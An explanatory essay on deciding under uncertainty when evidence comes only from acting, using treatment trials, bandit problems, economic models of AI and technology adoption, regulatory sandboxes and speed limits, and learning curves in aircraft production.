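# Learning by Taking the Risk: How to Decide When Information Arrives Only by Acting

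## What acting can teach that waiting cannot

Some information does not exist until somebody acts. Doctors find out how a new drug works in patients by giving it to patients, and a shop finds out how many customers will pay a higher price by charging it. Textbook problems in decision theory often start instead from information that a person can gather before choosing, such as a forecast, a survey or an expert's opinion. When information comes only from acting, a person has to consider both the action's direct result and what it will reveal for later decisions. Several disciplines have worked on this problem, and *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) tabulates their different terms. A biostatistician assigns patients to treatments and a marketer allocates impressions to advertisements, but the mathematics is the same.

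### A treatment nobody has tried

Suppose a standard treatment cures 60% of patients, and doctors have used it long enough to be sure of the figure. A new treatment is either good, curing 80%, or bad, curing 20%. A doctor has no reason to favour either possibility, so she gives each a probability of one half. This is her prior, the probability she gives to a hypothesis before seeing a piece of evidence. Her expected cure rate for the new treatment is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 50%.

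The standard treatment is therefore better by ten points for the next patient and for every patient after that. Patients on the standard treatment add to a record the doctor already trusts, but she learns nothing about the new treatment from their recoveries. After a thousand of them, her probability that the new treatment is good is still one half. If it is good, she is losing 20 cures in every hundred patients, and she cannot discover this from her own files.

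Now let her give the new treatment to one patient, who recovers. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the prior. She multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then divides by the total:

P(good | cure) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The result, 80%, is her posterior, the probability she gives to the hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Her expected cure rate for the new treatment rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, above the standard 60%. If the patient does not recover, the same arithmetic gives a posterior of 20% and an expected rate of 32%. Working in odds is often quicker. Each cure multiplies the odds that the treatment is good by four, and each failure divides them by four, so one cure and one failure cancel out.

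Suppose that 100 more patients will come, and that she settles their treatment on the strength of this one trial.

| Result of the trial | Probability | Posterior that the treatment is good | Expected cure rate of the new treatment | Treatment for the next 100 | Expected extra cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 50% | 80% | 68% | New | 8 |
| No cure | 50% | 20% | 32% | Standard | 0 |

The trial loses 0.1 expected cures on the first patient, who has a 50% chance of recovery instead of the 60% the standard treatment offered. It gains half of 8, or 4, expected cures. The doctor has no grounds for expecting good news, because her posterior, averaged over the two results, equals her prior. She gains because she can respond differently to good and bad news.

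The value of information is the expected gain from changing a later decision in response to it. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) separates the value of perfect information from the value of a sample, and both from the net gain after subtracting what is given up to obtain the sample. If the doctor could learn the truth outright, she would expect 70 cures among the 100 patients (80 or 60, with equal probability) instead of the 60 she expects now, so perfect information is worth 10 cures. One patient's result is worth 4 cures, and the net gain is 3.9. These figures slightly understate the case for the trial, because in practice she would keep watching results and could change her mind again.

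### What the gain depends on

The gain from the trial grows with the number of people who can benefit, while the expected loss stays at 0.1 cures. Each later patient adds 0.04 expected cures (half of the eight-point improvement), so the trial is worthwhile if there are at least three of them. With only two, the expected loss is larger than the gain, and a doctor who considers only her current patient makes the right choice.

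Discounting, or giving less weight to later results, has much the same effect as having fewer patients. The better reason to discount here is that a third drug may replace both treatments before the lesson has helped many patients. Few people would argue that a later patient's recovery matters less. If the weight falls by 5% with each patient, the 100 later patients count as much as about 19, and the gain drops from 4 cures to roughly 0.76, which still makes the trial well worth running.

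Reversibility matters more than either. An action is reversible if the decider can return to the alternative afterwards, and irreversible if she cannot. The calculation above assumed that the doctor could go back to the standard treatment after a failure. Imagine instead that the new treatment needs equipment that takes the place of the old, so that whoever starts with it must give it to all 101 patients. She would then expect 50.5 cures against 60.6. The first dose is medically the same and her uncertainty is the same, but a step that was worth nearly four cures now loses ten, because she will learn the truth and be unable to use it. A trial that might end in catastrophe is the extreme case, since it can leave nobody to apply the lesson to. (A choice of treatment can of course be reversible for the hospital and irreversible for the patient who received it.)

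Exploring means choosing an option in order to find out about it, and exploiting means choosing the option that looks best on present knowledge. The two conflict when every trial uses up an opportunity. *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952) describes this dilemma for a statistician who has a fixed number of observations and wants to use a preliminary sample to decide how to divide the rest. A small preliminary sample is a poor guide, but a large one leaves too few observations for its guidance to do much good.

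In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), William Thompson, a pathologist at Yale, proposed an early compromise in which each treatment's share of patients rises with the probability that it is the better one, rather than staying equal until some date when one treatment is dropped entirely. He tried the idea with ball bearings in a cardboard box. In four runs of 40 imaginary patients, with one treatment that always failed and another that failed half the time, the useless treatment went to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients. Equal shares would have given it to 20. The runs were small and Thompson himself thought the machine crude, but they show how quickly a decider can reduce the harm of exploring by using results as they arrive.

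### When information is worth having

Information has value only if it can change a later decision that the decider is still able to make.

Information helps a decision-maker only if it could change the decision, but people often overlook this because learning something feels like progress even when it doesn't affect what they do. The doctor should switch to the new treatment only when her probability that it is good exceeds two-thirds, the point at which its expected cure rate reaches 60%. Suppose a laboratory assay comes out positive for 60% of good treatments and 40% of bad ones. A positive result raises her probability from 50% to 60% and the expected cure rate to 56%. She would still prescribe the standard treatment, as she would after a negative result, so the assay is worth nothing even though it shifts her belief. A lecture in the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* makes the same point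 about an investor who already plans to buy a risky stock. An expert's correct prediction that the market will rise adds nothing, but a prediction of a fall has value because it leads the investor to choose a savings account instead.

The amount of uncertainty a piece of information removes does not determine its value. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, the operations researcher Alan Washburn imagines a commander deciding whether to fire at a tank that is hostile with probability 0.9 and friendly with probability 0.1. The tank's serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. By Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, learning whether the number is odd removes a full bit, while learning which side the tank belongs to removes only 0.469 of a bit, even though the side is what the commander needs to know.

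Applying this condition one test at a time can miss the value of tests that would change the decision only in combination. Two independent positive results from the weak assay would raise the doctor's probability to 69%, just past the two-thirds mark, and she would switch. Running the assay twice is therefore worth about 0.4 cures per hundred patients, even though running it once is worth zero. So the decider should value the whole plan of inquiry, including what she will do if the early results are encouraging.

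Washburn illustrates the need for the power to decide with an American general's worry that soldiers with more information might "just die smarter". In the treatment case, an irreversible commitment can remove that power, as with the replaced equipment, and so can delay. Jacko's model assumes that each patient's result is known before the next patient arrives, which is not true of many treatments. If the outcome takes so long to appear that only two of the 100 patients are still waiting, the trial loses more than it gains, however clear the result.

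### Acting, waiting and testing

The doctor had to act because the example assumes she could learn about the new treatment only by treating patients. That assumption seldom holds in real decisions. *Learning by acting* means gaining information that exists only because someone took the risky action. *Learning by waiting* means gaining information that arrives as time passes, whether or not anyone takes the action. *Learning by testing* means gaining information from a trial, model or simulation that does not expose anyone to the full risk.

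A weather forecast is an example of learning by waiting, since it arrives whether or not any aircraft take off. Washburn reports a military planning model by Griggs, Parnell and Lehmkuhl that scores an air campaign by the value of targets destroyed minus the value of aircraft lost. Planners who adapt to the forecast score 139.7 and those without one score 119.4, so the forecast adds 20.3 to the score.

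A trial is worth less when the same information is already on its way. Suppose another hospital will publish a conclusive study of the new treatment after the doctor has seen three more patients. Trying the treatment on the first could help only the other two, which isn't enough to justify the risk to that patient. If 50 patients will come before the study is published, the trial gains about two cures and she should go ahead. The case for a trial therefore depends on how long she would otherwise have to wait, as well as on how little she knows.

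A test can be better still. If a laboratory assay came out positive for 80% of good treatments and 20% of bad ones, a positive result would be exactly as strong evidence as one patient's recovery, and the doctor would have the four cures without the loss of 0.1. But an assay that comes out positive equally often for good and bad treatments leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how many times the laboratory repeats it. People who disagree about whether to take a risky step often disagree about how well the results of a safe test predict what would happen in practice.

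### Passive and active learning

Two doctors may both use Bayes' rule correctly and still learn at very different rates if one learns passively and the other actively. Passive learning means updating on whatever data arrive, while active learning means choosing actions partly for the information they will yield. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes active learning, in the tradition of Bayesian statistics, as weighing what must be given up to acquire information against the value of better decisions later.

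In the original case the passive doctor learns nothing, because the treatment that looks best is the one she already understands. If the standard treatment cured only 45% of patients, she would prescribe the new one because its expected cure rate is 50%, and she would learn from the results without having set out to. But she would stop as soon as failures outnumbered cures by one, because her expected cure rate for the new treatment would then be 32%, and after stopping she would get no further evidence that could change her mind. A treatment that truly cures 80% of patients has a one in five chance of failing the first one. If patients keep coming, there is a 25% chance that its failures will at some point outnumber its cures, and the passive doctor would then permanently abandon a good treatment even though she had calculated correctly.

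An active learner would keep trying the new treatment for longer. Suppose the first attempt fails and 100 patients will follow the next one. Trying the new treatment again gives up 0.13 expected cures, because its expected cure rate is now 32%, against 45% for the alternative. But a success would raise that rate back to 50%, which would mean five extra cures over the next 100 patients. The chance of a success is 32%, so the expected gain is about 1.6 cures. Robbins proved that a decider can bring the long-run average up to that of the better option by following whichever option has the better record so far, except for prearranged returns to each option at ever longer intervals.

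### Origins

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, argued that someone who must act before more results arrive may rightly be guided by the few already available. The statistician Don Berry, interviewed in *Celebrating 70* (2012), quotes Thompson's hope of saving people "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment". During the Second World War Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which the statistician takes observations one by one and may stop at any point. Robbins built on Wald's work when he posed the problem of choosing between two unknown options trial by trial. Jacko notes that Robbins apparently did not know of Thompson's papers. In the early 1960s Alexander Feldbaum brought the question into control engineering as dual control. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow modelled productivity growth as a by-product of experience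 in production. According to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026), technology companies rediscovered Thompson's rule in the 2000s and now use it widely for online optimisation.

### The order of work

Someone facing a risky step should first establish whether she can learn what she wants to know only by acting, because waiting or testing may teach her the same thing with less risk. If she does have to act, records of past production give some idea of how fast people learn from experience. She can then estimate what a single trial is worth, choose how large to make it, and divide a longer project into stages that each reveal something. Other people may be experimenting with the same thing, which changes the value of her own trial. After that, she has to deal with the chance that a trial ends in catastrophe and decide how much reassurance to take from earlier steps that ended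 safely.

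## Establishing whether the knowledge comes from acting or from waiting

Two people can agree on how much good a new technology does, how much harm it might do and how likely that harm is, and still recommend opposite first steps because they disagree about where evidence of the harm would come from. Someone who thinks it comes only from using the technology has a reason to start using it, while someone who thinks it comes with time has a reason to wait. Economists have analyzed this disagreement in most detail for the adoption of artificial intelligence, but the same algebra would apply equally well to a pesticide or a new kind of bank loan.

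### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows the effect with a small model. A planner, meaning a decider who cares about everyone's welfare, chooses how widely to adopt a technology in each of two periods. Adoption, x, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period, but with probability μ the technology is harmful and full adoption also does damage d. Because d is larger than b, nobody would want a technology they knew to be harmful. Results in the second period count δ times as much as results in the first.

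If the technology is harmful, the planner receives a warning before the second period with probability x. Adoption by a tenth of the economy therefore gives her a one in ten chance of finding out, and full adoption makes it certain. A harmless technology never sets off a warning. When no warning comes, Bayes' rule lowers her probability of harm from μ to

μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx)

Gans calls this "learning by doing", though economists more often use that phrase for costs that fall as production accumulates. It is learning by acting, because there would be no warning if nobody had adopted.

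Let b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who expects to learn nothing adopts the technology if b > μd, so she adopts if her probability of harm, μ, is below 0.25.

Suppose first that she can undo adoption. Full adoption in the first period is then worth

(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b = (1 − 4μ) + 0.9(1 − μ)

The first term is the expected result of the first period. The second is the benefit of continuing, which she gets only if the technology is harmless, because otherwise she will have found out and stopped. The total is positive when μ is below 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At μ = 0.3, for example, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, so she should adopt everywhere, although she should not adopt at all if she could not learn from it.

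In this model, a planner at μ = 0.3 would be making a mistake if she tried the technology on a small part of the economy as a precaution. If she adopts less than 22% and gets no bad news, her probability of harm is still above 0.25, so she will stop there, having accepted an expected loss for no purpose. She is already inclined to refuse and needs good news to change her mind, but a small trial has only a small chance of producing decisive bad news and no chance of producing decisive good news. Above 22%, each further unit of adoption adds value, so the best choice is either full adoption or none.

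Now suppose that adoption is irreversible, so that whatever she adopts in the first period stays in the second. A warning can still stop her from adopting more. If silence would persuade her to adopt everywhere, the expected value of a first step x has three parts:

- the first period, x(b − μd);
- the second period after silence, δ[(1 − μx)b − μ(1 − x)d];
- the second period after a warning, when she is stuck with x, −δμx²(d − b).

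Adding them and collecting terms gives

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero at x = 0, because she learns nothing, and zero again at x = 1, because she learns everything and can no longer use it. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best first step:

x = 1/2 + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

At μ = 0.2 this is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or 0.69. The planner would adopt the technology everywhere if she expected to learn nothing, but the prospect of learning makes her hold it back from about a third of the economy. The same prospect makes a slightly pessimistic planner adopt more. At μ = 0.27 she would refuse the technology if she expected to learn nothing, but a first step of 0.45 is worth taking for what she may learn. The gain is small (0.07), and once μ passes 0.29 she does best to adopt nothing.

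The formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft differ from these. His formula for the reversible threshold has a minus sign where it needs a plus, which would change the threshold from 0.39 to 0.61, and his formula for the irreversible step would give 0.94 instead of 0.69. His cut-off for adopting nothing comes to 0.33. None of the three follows from the objectives in the same draft, so anyone using the model should work from the objectives. Correcting the formulas doesn't change the direction of the main result, since the reversible threshold exceeds b/d whenever d exceeds b. In the version published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning from real-world adoption generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is reversible.

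### When time brings the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, start from the opposite assumption. In their economy each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster ahead, meaning that the new technology turns out to have widespread harmful uses, and if it strikes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. For as long as no disaster comes, society's probability that there will be one falls according to

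dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there is to be one. The share of sectors using the technology does not appear in the equation, so society learns just as fast if nobody has adopted it.

In their numerical example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. Planners should then adopt very slowly. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the best path takes about 40 years to reach every sector, and no sector should switch for roughly the first 18. If it raises growth to 3.8%, the path takes almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities. Learning explains only part of this slowness. The two technologies also start out equally good, so there is little to gain by switching at first. But the assumption about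 learning matters a great deal. In this model, 18 years without a disaster lower the probability to about 9%, even though nobody has used the technology. If only use could reveal the danger, the probability would still be 20% after those 18 years.

Acemoglu and Lensman say they assume this for simplicity, and that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. That is plausible for misuses that show up among early users, such as fraud. But it supports learning from limited adoption, while the equation applies equally when nobody has adopted the technology. They leave deliberate experimentation in a few sectors to future work.

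Gans carries their assumption over into his own model by replacing the chance of a warning, x, with a constant. Let λ now stand for the chance that a period of waiting reveals the harm, if there is any. With irreversible adoption, and a planner who would adopt everywhere after silence, the value of a first step becomes

V(x) = (x + δ)(b − μd) + δμλ(d − b)(1 − x)

Each unit of early adoption now adds b − μd, the expected benefit of having the technology one period sooner, and subtracts δμλ(d − b), the expected loss from being stuck with it after a warning. At μ = 0.2, the net gain per unit is 0.2 − 0.54λ. If waiting reveals harm with probability λ = 0.5, the net gain is −0.07, so the best first step is zero. She would get 0.45 by waiting and 0.38 by adopting everywhere at once. The net gain is zero at λ = 0.2/0.54, or about 0.37, and below that she should adopt everywhere immediately. Because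 V is linear in x, a partial step is never better than both waiting and adopting everywhere.

If she can undo adoption, she adopts when the first period looks worthwhile on its own and otherwise waits, because she will hear the same news either way. The table gives the best first step for the same b, d and δ under each assumption.

| Source of the evidence | Reversible adoption, μ = 0.3 | Irreversible adoption, μ = 0.2 |
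|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Acting only | 1 | 0.69 |
| Waiting only, λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The planner has the same beliefs and preferences throughout both columns. When the evidence comes from acting instead of waiting, she moves from no adoption to full adoption in one column and to more than two-thirds adoption in the other.

Gans calls the waiting case "lab learning", which combines two things a decider should separate, the passage of time and the research done during it. Only the research produces evidence, so the value of λ depends on who is doing it, with what money and with what access to the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's plain-language summary of Gans's study, makes the same point about a pause in AI development, treating it as justified by what people would learn during it.

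### Testing on a few people first

A planner who can learn about a technology only from its use may be able to try it, before adopting it widely, on a group small enough to limit the damage but large enough to be informative. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this approach as beta testing, in which a developer releases an algorithm to a limited number of users before deciding on a general release. This is learning by acting for the users who take part, but close to learning by testing for everyone else.

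They assume that a test on n people produces information with probability (n/κ)^α, up to a sample of κ people, at which point information is certain. The exponent α is below one, so the first participants add the most. The best sample balances what the information is worth later against the harm expected from each extra participant now. Write N for the population and Λ for the ratio of those two quantities per person, adjusted for time. The sample is then

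n = κ × the smaller of 1 and (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose α is one half and testing on a tenth of the population is enough for certainty. The formula then reduces to κ times (5Λ)², capped at κ. If the later gain per person is a tenth of the present loss, the planner should test on 2.5% of the population, which gives her an even chance of learning something. If the gain is at least a fifth of the loss, she should test on the full 10%.

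This recommendation seems to conflict with the earlier finding that a small trial can be worthless, because the two models differ in what a small sample can show. In Gans's model, it can give a clear warning but only weak reassurance. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test that works at all may produce a signal favourable enough to justify release, so even a very small sample has some chance of changing a pessimist's mind. They also leave out the fixed cost of setting up a test, and say that including it would leave some algorithms neither tested nor released. Before choosing a small trial, a decision-maker should ask whether a favourable result could be strong enough to justify going ahead.

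A good test substantially changes the results of the running example. Suppose a sample of 10% would reveal the harm for certain and a smaller one would reveal nothing. With irreversible adoption and μ = 0.2, testing on that 10% is worth 0.686, compared with 0.434 for the best step when the chance of a warning equals the share of adopters. With reversible adoption, the planner should still adopt everywhere at once if μ is below 0.25, because full adoption reveals the harm just as surely and is expected to bring a net benefit in the meantime. If μ is between 0.25 and 0.77, she should run the test, whereas without it she would adopt nothing once μ passed 0.39.

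Guerreiro and colleagues do not expect developers to choose the right sample size without regulation. A developer bears little of the harm to other people and is assumed to be more optimistic about it than the regulator. A tax equal to the expected harm would have to correct for this optimism, which the regulator cannot observe. A developer required to report its beliefs would pretend to be more pessimistic than it was to lower its tax. They show that a two-stage rule does better. In the first stage, the regulator allows a general release if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise caps the number of users at the best sample size. In the second, it uses the results to approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. This rule achieves the best outcome according to the regulator's own beliefs, so if the regulator is wrong about the risk, the test will be the wrong size.

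Such rules have precedents. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a regulatory sandbox in 2015, in which firms try products on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite the AI company Anthropic, which released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, partly to learn about the model's risks.

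The sandbox result depends on being able to withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which reduces the rule to a single decision to allow or forbid. This assumption is too strong if only the tested part is irreversible. In Gans's model, a planner who can never take back the first 69% still benefits from knowing whether to add the rest. The same would hold for a sandbox whose participants could not be restored to their earlier position.

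### When acting and waiting both teach

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows evidence to come from both acting and waiting. A firm raises the level of a technology over time and cannot lower it again. The technology is either good or bad for society, and what anyone can know about this depends on both the level reached and the date, so raising the level reveals something, and so does letting time pass at a fixed level.

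Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow the two sources to depend on each other, because with risky technologies, later information can change the meaning of results collected earlier at lower levels. An odd reading that engineers dismissed as noise in the first year may look like an early symptom in the third. They therefore reject the independence assumption used in much of the mathematics of learning along two dimensions. Under that assumption, once people know everything available at the present level and date, further waiting would not help them predict what a higher level would reveal.

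The firm in their model is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it does not bear all the harm or because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator responds with an adaptive speed limit, a ceiling on the level of the technology at each date. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the ceiling and faces a prohibitive penalty if it goes above. The ceiling never falls, because the technology is irreversible. How far the ceiling rises depends on what the regulator has learned from both scale and time. A loose equivalent in the running example, where learning comes only from acting, would be a ceiling of 0.69 in the first period. In the second, the ceiling would rise to 1 if no warning had come and stay at 0.69 otherwise.

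The regulator sets the ceiling at the path she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information. The first theorem states that this ceiling gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever else the firm may know, and however much more willing than society it is to take risks, society does at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, and no other rule or tax guarantees more. The argument is that a firm more willing than society to take risks will stop short of the ceiling only when it has learned something discouraging or sees value in holding back, and society, being more cautious, would then want to slow down too.

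Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to her rule. A policy is time-consistent if, after any sequence of events, no replacement for the rest of it would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that when the technology can take only finitely many levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and optimal in the worst case over the firm's information and preferences. A regulator who cannot bind her successors therefore has a reason to prefer it to a schedule of taxes with the same worst-case guarantee.

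Both theorems assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator at every level and date. The regulator need not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants. But she must be able to observe the level the technology has reached, put values on the good and bad cases, and say how likely each kind of evidence is to appear as scale and time increase. Without those likelihoods, she cannot work out her own best path, and so cannot set the ceiling. Koh and Sanguanmoo give her a good form for her rule, but she must still establish how much of the evidence would come from acting and how much from waiting.

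They also point out that waiting can give people time to build defences, such as new laws or safety research. A decider should count this benefit separately from learning, because it exists even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

### Tracing each unknown to its source

A decider usually faces several unknowns, with different sources of information. She should list them and drop any that would not change her decision. For each one that remains, she should name the observation that would settle it and ask two questions. If nobody took the step for a year, would that observation exist by the end of it? If everybody took the step tomorrow, would it exist by the end of the week? A yes to the first suggests waiting or testing, and a yes to the second suggests acting. If both answers are no, the evidence probably needs use and time together.

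Finally, she should look for a cheaper substitute and ask how well it predicts what would happen in full use. Gans suggests that laboratory results carry over when the process under study works the same way outside the laboratory, as it often does for drugs and building materials. They carry over less well when people change their behaviour in response. A test may show a technology's direct effect on its user but miss the effects that appear only after everyone else has adjusted.

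A school authority might have to decide whether to give every pupil an AI tutoring program. Acemoglu and Lensman mention secondary education as an area where adoption might be irreversible. Gans mentions that the short-run harm there, such as harder assessment and less motivated pupils, could differ from the long-run effect. The authority's list might look like this.

| What the authority does not know | What would reveal it | Cheaper substitute |
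|---|---|---|
| How often the program gives wrong answers | Checking its answers | Teachers can do this before any pupil uses it |
| Whether pupils who rely on it learn less | A school year of use | A few classes, followed for the year |
| How exams and teaching change once everyone has it | Use across the whole system | One district, which would miss changes to national exams |
| Whether a better program is coming | Time | None, but waiting costs little if the present program adds little |

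The rows need different steps, and the authority can take several of them at once, so it would be wrong to give one answer for the whole list. Somebody who thinks only of the first row will want tests before any adoption, while somebody who thinks only of the third will say that tests are useless and the schools should go ahead without them.

The same exercise should cover reversibility, because the authority may be able to change it. In a commentary distributed by Project Syndicate, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage, and reforms that make adoption easier to undo. In the running example, at μ = 0.2 and with learning by acting only, the best plan is worth 0.434 if adoption is irreversible and 0.92 if it is reversible. An authority that kept its old exams and textbooks usable would gain some of that difference.

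A single row can also have a mixed source, and treating it as a pure one leads to a poor choice. Return to irreversible adoption with μ = 0.2, and suppose that a period of waiting would reveal harm with probability 0.5 and that adoption would independently reveal it with probability x. The chance of a warning is then 0.5 + 0.5x. Putting this into the objective gives a best first step of 0.37. (The match with the earlier switch point is an accident of choosing 0.5.)

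| What the planner believes | First step she takes | What that step is really worth |
|---|---|---|
| Only waiting teaches | 0 | 0.450 |
| Only acting teaches | 0.69 | 0.460 |
| Both teach | 0.37 | 0.487 |

A planner who assumes she can learn only by waiting gives up the benefits and the evidence that a moderate start would bring. If she assumes she can learn only by acting, she adopts too much, irreversibly, to find out what she might have learned by waiting.

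A planner who mistakenly thinks that only waiting reveals harm can be too bold as well as too cautious. If a period of waiting reveals harm with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, the probability is below the switch point of 0.37, so she adopts everywhere at once. That choice is worth 0.380, while a first step of 0.55 would have been worth 0.456, because she could have learned from the part she adopted in time to spare the rest.

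These figures assume that the two sources are independent, and often they are not. Some drugs have a side effect that takes five years to appear. A hospital learns nothing about the side effect if it waits five years without prescribing the drug, or if it prescribes the drug to thousands of patients but follows them for only a month. The evidence comes from treating some patients early and following them for five years, and treating more patients in the first month will not make it arrive sooner.

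## Measuring how fast experience teaches: learning by doing in production

Someone who knows that some of the evidence will come only from acting still needs to know how much each step is likely to teach her. Factories have the best records on this. They count every unit and note what it took to make, and engineers and economists have studied those figures since the 1930s. Economists use "learning by doing" to mean that costs fall as production accumulates. This learning is passive, because nobody builds one aircraft to find out how to build the next. Its speed is therefore a rough guide to how much people learn from experience when they don't plan to.

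### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported that a plant needed less labour, material and overhead per aircraft as it built more of the same model. Economists now write his finding as

c = c₁ × Z^(−b)

where c is the cost of the latest unit, c₁ the cost of the first, Z cumulative output and b the strength of the effect. A doubling of Z multiplies cost by 2^(−b) whatever the starting point, so each doubling lowers cost by the same proportion, 1 − 2^(−b). That proportion is the learning rate. Wright's estimates made 20% the standard figure among engineers, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

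If unit cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the plant's 1,024th unit, reached after ten doublings, costs about 11% as much as the first (0.8^10). Most of that fall comes early. The 100th unit already costs only 23% as much as the first, while after the 1,024th the plant would have to build nearly 7,800 more to halve the cost again. If people learn from a risky activity in the same way, they learn far more from each of the first few repetitions than from later ones.

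*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright looked only at better ways of making a fixed design. He thought that workers became familiar with the process and materials and got better tools. Later researchers applied his formula to whole industries over several product generations. They usually call the result an experience curve.

In his 1962 model of growth, Arrow measured experience by cumulative investment and assumed that each new machine incorporates whatever producers know when they build it. A firm that invests therefore adds to knowledge that other firms use without paying, and firms left to themselves invest too little. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years with no new investment. (The example fits awkwardly with a measure of experience based on investment.)

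### Where the knowledge is kept

A learning rate measures how fast production improves, but not what people learned or who would still know it if production stopped. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) used detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant to study how it acquired, passed on and stored knowledge. They traced learning from hundreds of separate processes along the line up to the productivity of the whole plant. Workers played a large part in acquiring the knowledge but did not retain most of it themselves. Levitt and colleagues link this to the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, if a worker notices that a part keeps coming loose and the plant changes the tool or the instructions, someone hired the next day benefits too.

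Lockheed's experience with the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, was much less reassuring. The company built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and annual output varied from 4 to 42 with the state of the airline business. For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) obtained the direct labour hours for each aircraft. The hours for the first 112 look like an ordinary learning curve with a rate of 30%, and the 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. Hours then climbed to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. Wright's law cannot describe this rise, because it ties hours to cumulative output, which never falls.

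Benkard replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that decays:

E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + aircraft built last month

If δ is 1, no experience is lost and the formula gives cumulative output again. His estimate was 0.96, so after a year Lockheed retained only 0.96^12, or 61%, of the experience it had started with. Allowing for forgetting removed more than three-quarters of the error that the ordinary curve left. He also tested whether a strike in late 1977, economies of scale or the difficulty of changing the production rate could explain the rise in hours, and none did.

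Part of the rise came from a new version that Lockheed introduced in 1978. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout, and Lockheed built it in the same plants as the old one. Benkard estimates that experience building one version was only about 70% as useful for building the other. By that estimate, the first aircraft of the new version took 25% more labour than another of the old version would have.

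Forgetting also limits how much a plant can learn at a steady rate of production. If it builds q aircraft a month, its stock of experience settles at q/(1 − 0.96), or 25 months' output. At 20 aircraft a year, the stock levels off at about 42 aircraft, however many the plant goes on to build. At 40 a year, the limit is twice as high, and each aircraft eventually takes about 35% less labour than at 20 a year. If someone takes a risky step only every few years, with a new team each time, the tenth attempt may not draw on the previous nine.

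Benkard had no employment records, so he could not tell whether workers had forgotten their skills or left, but he suspects turnover. Under Lockheed's union agreement, senior staff could claim better jobs as they opened and displace junior staff during layoffs, and one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. When he wrote, researchers had documented forgetting in only three industries (aircraft, ships and service franchises), all labour-intensive with fairly high turnover. The car plant had built what it learned into its procedures, while much of what Lockheed learned seems to have stayed with workers who then changed jobs or left. An organisation that expects an interruption can check in advance whether its knowledge is in its procedures or mainly with its workers.

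### Separating experience from time

Even when cost falls smoothly for decades, experience may not be the cause. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much anyone produces. Suppose output has long grown by 30% a year. Cumulative output then also grows by 30% a year and doubles every 2.6 years, so a 20% learning rate lowers cost by 8.1% a year. The same data would fit Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, a fall of 8.1% a year that has nothing to do with production, or an 11% learning rate combined with a fall of 4.1% a year that would have happened anyway.

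The differences between these accounts start to matter when output departs from its trend. If cost is 100 in year 0 and output grows 30% a year for ten years, cost falls to 43 under every account. The table shows the two pure laws' predictions for year 15.

| What happens to output in years 10 to 15 | Growth in cumulative output | Cost under Wright's law | Cost if only time matters |
|---|---|---|---|
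| It keeps growing by 30% a year | 3.7 times | 28 | 28 |
| It stops | None | 43 | 28 |
| A government forces a rapid expansion | 16 times | 18 | 28 |

A government considering a subsidy wants to know about the last row, and fifteen years of steady growth would not help it find out.

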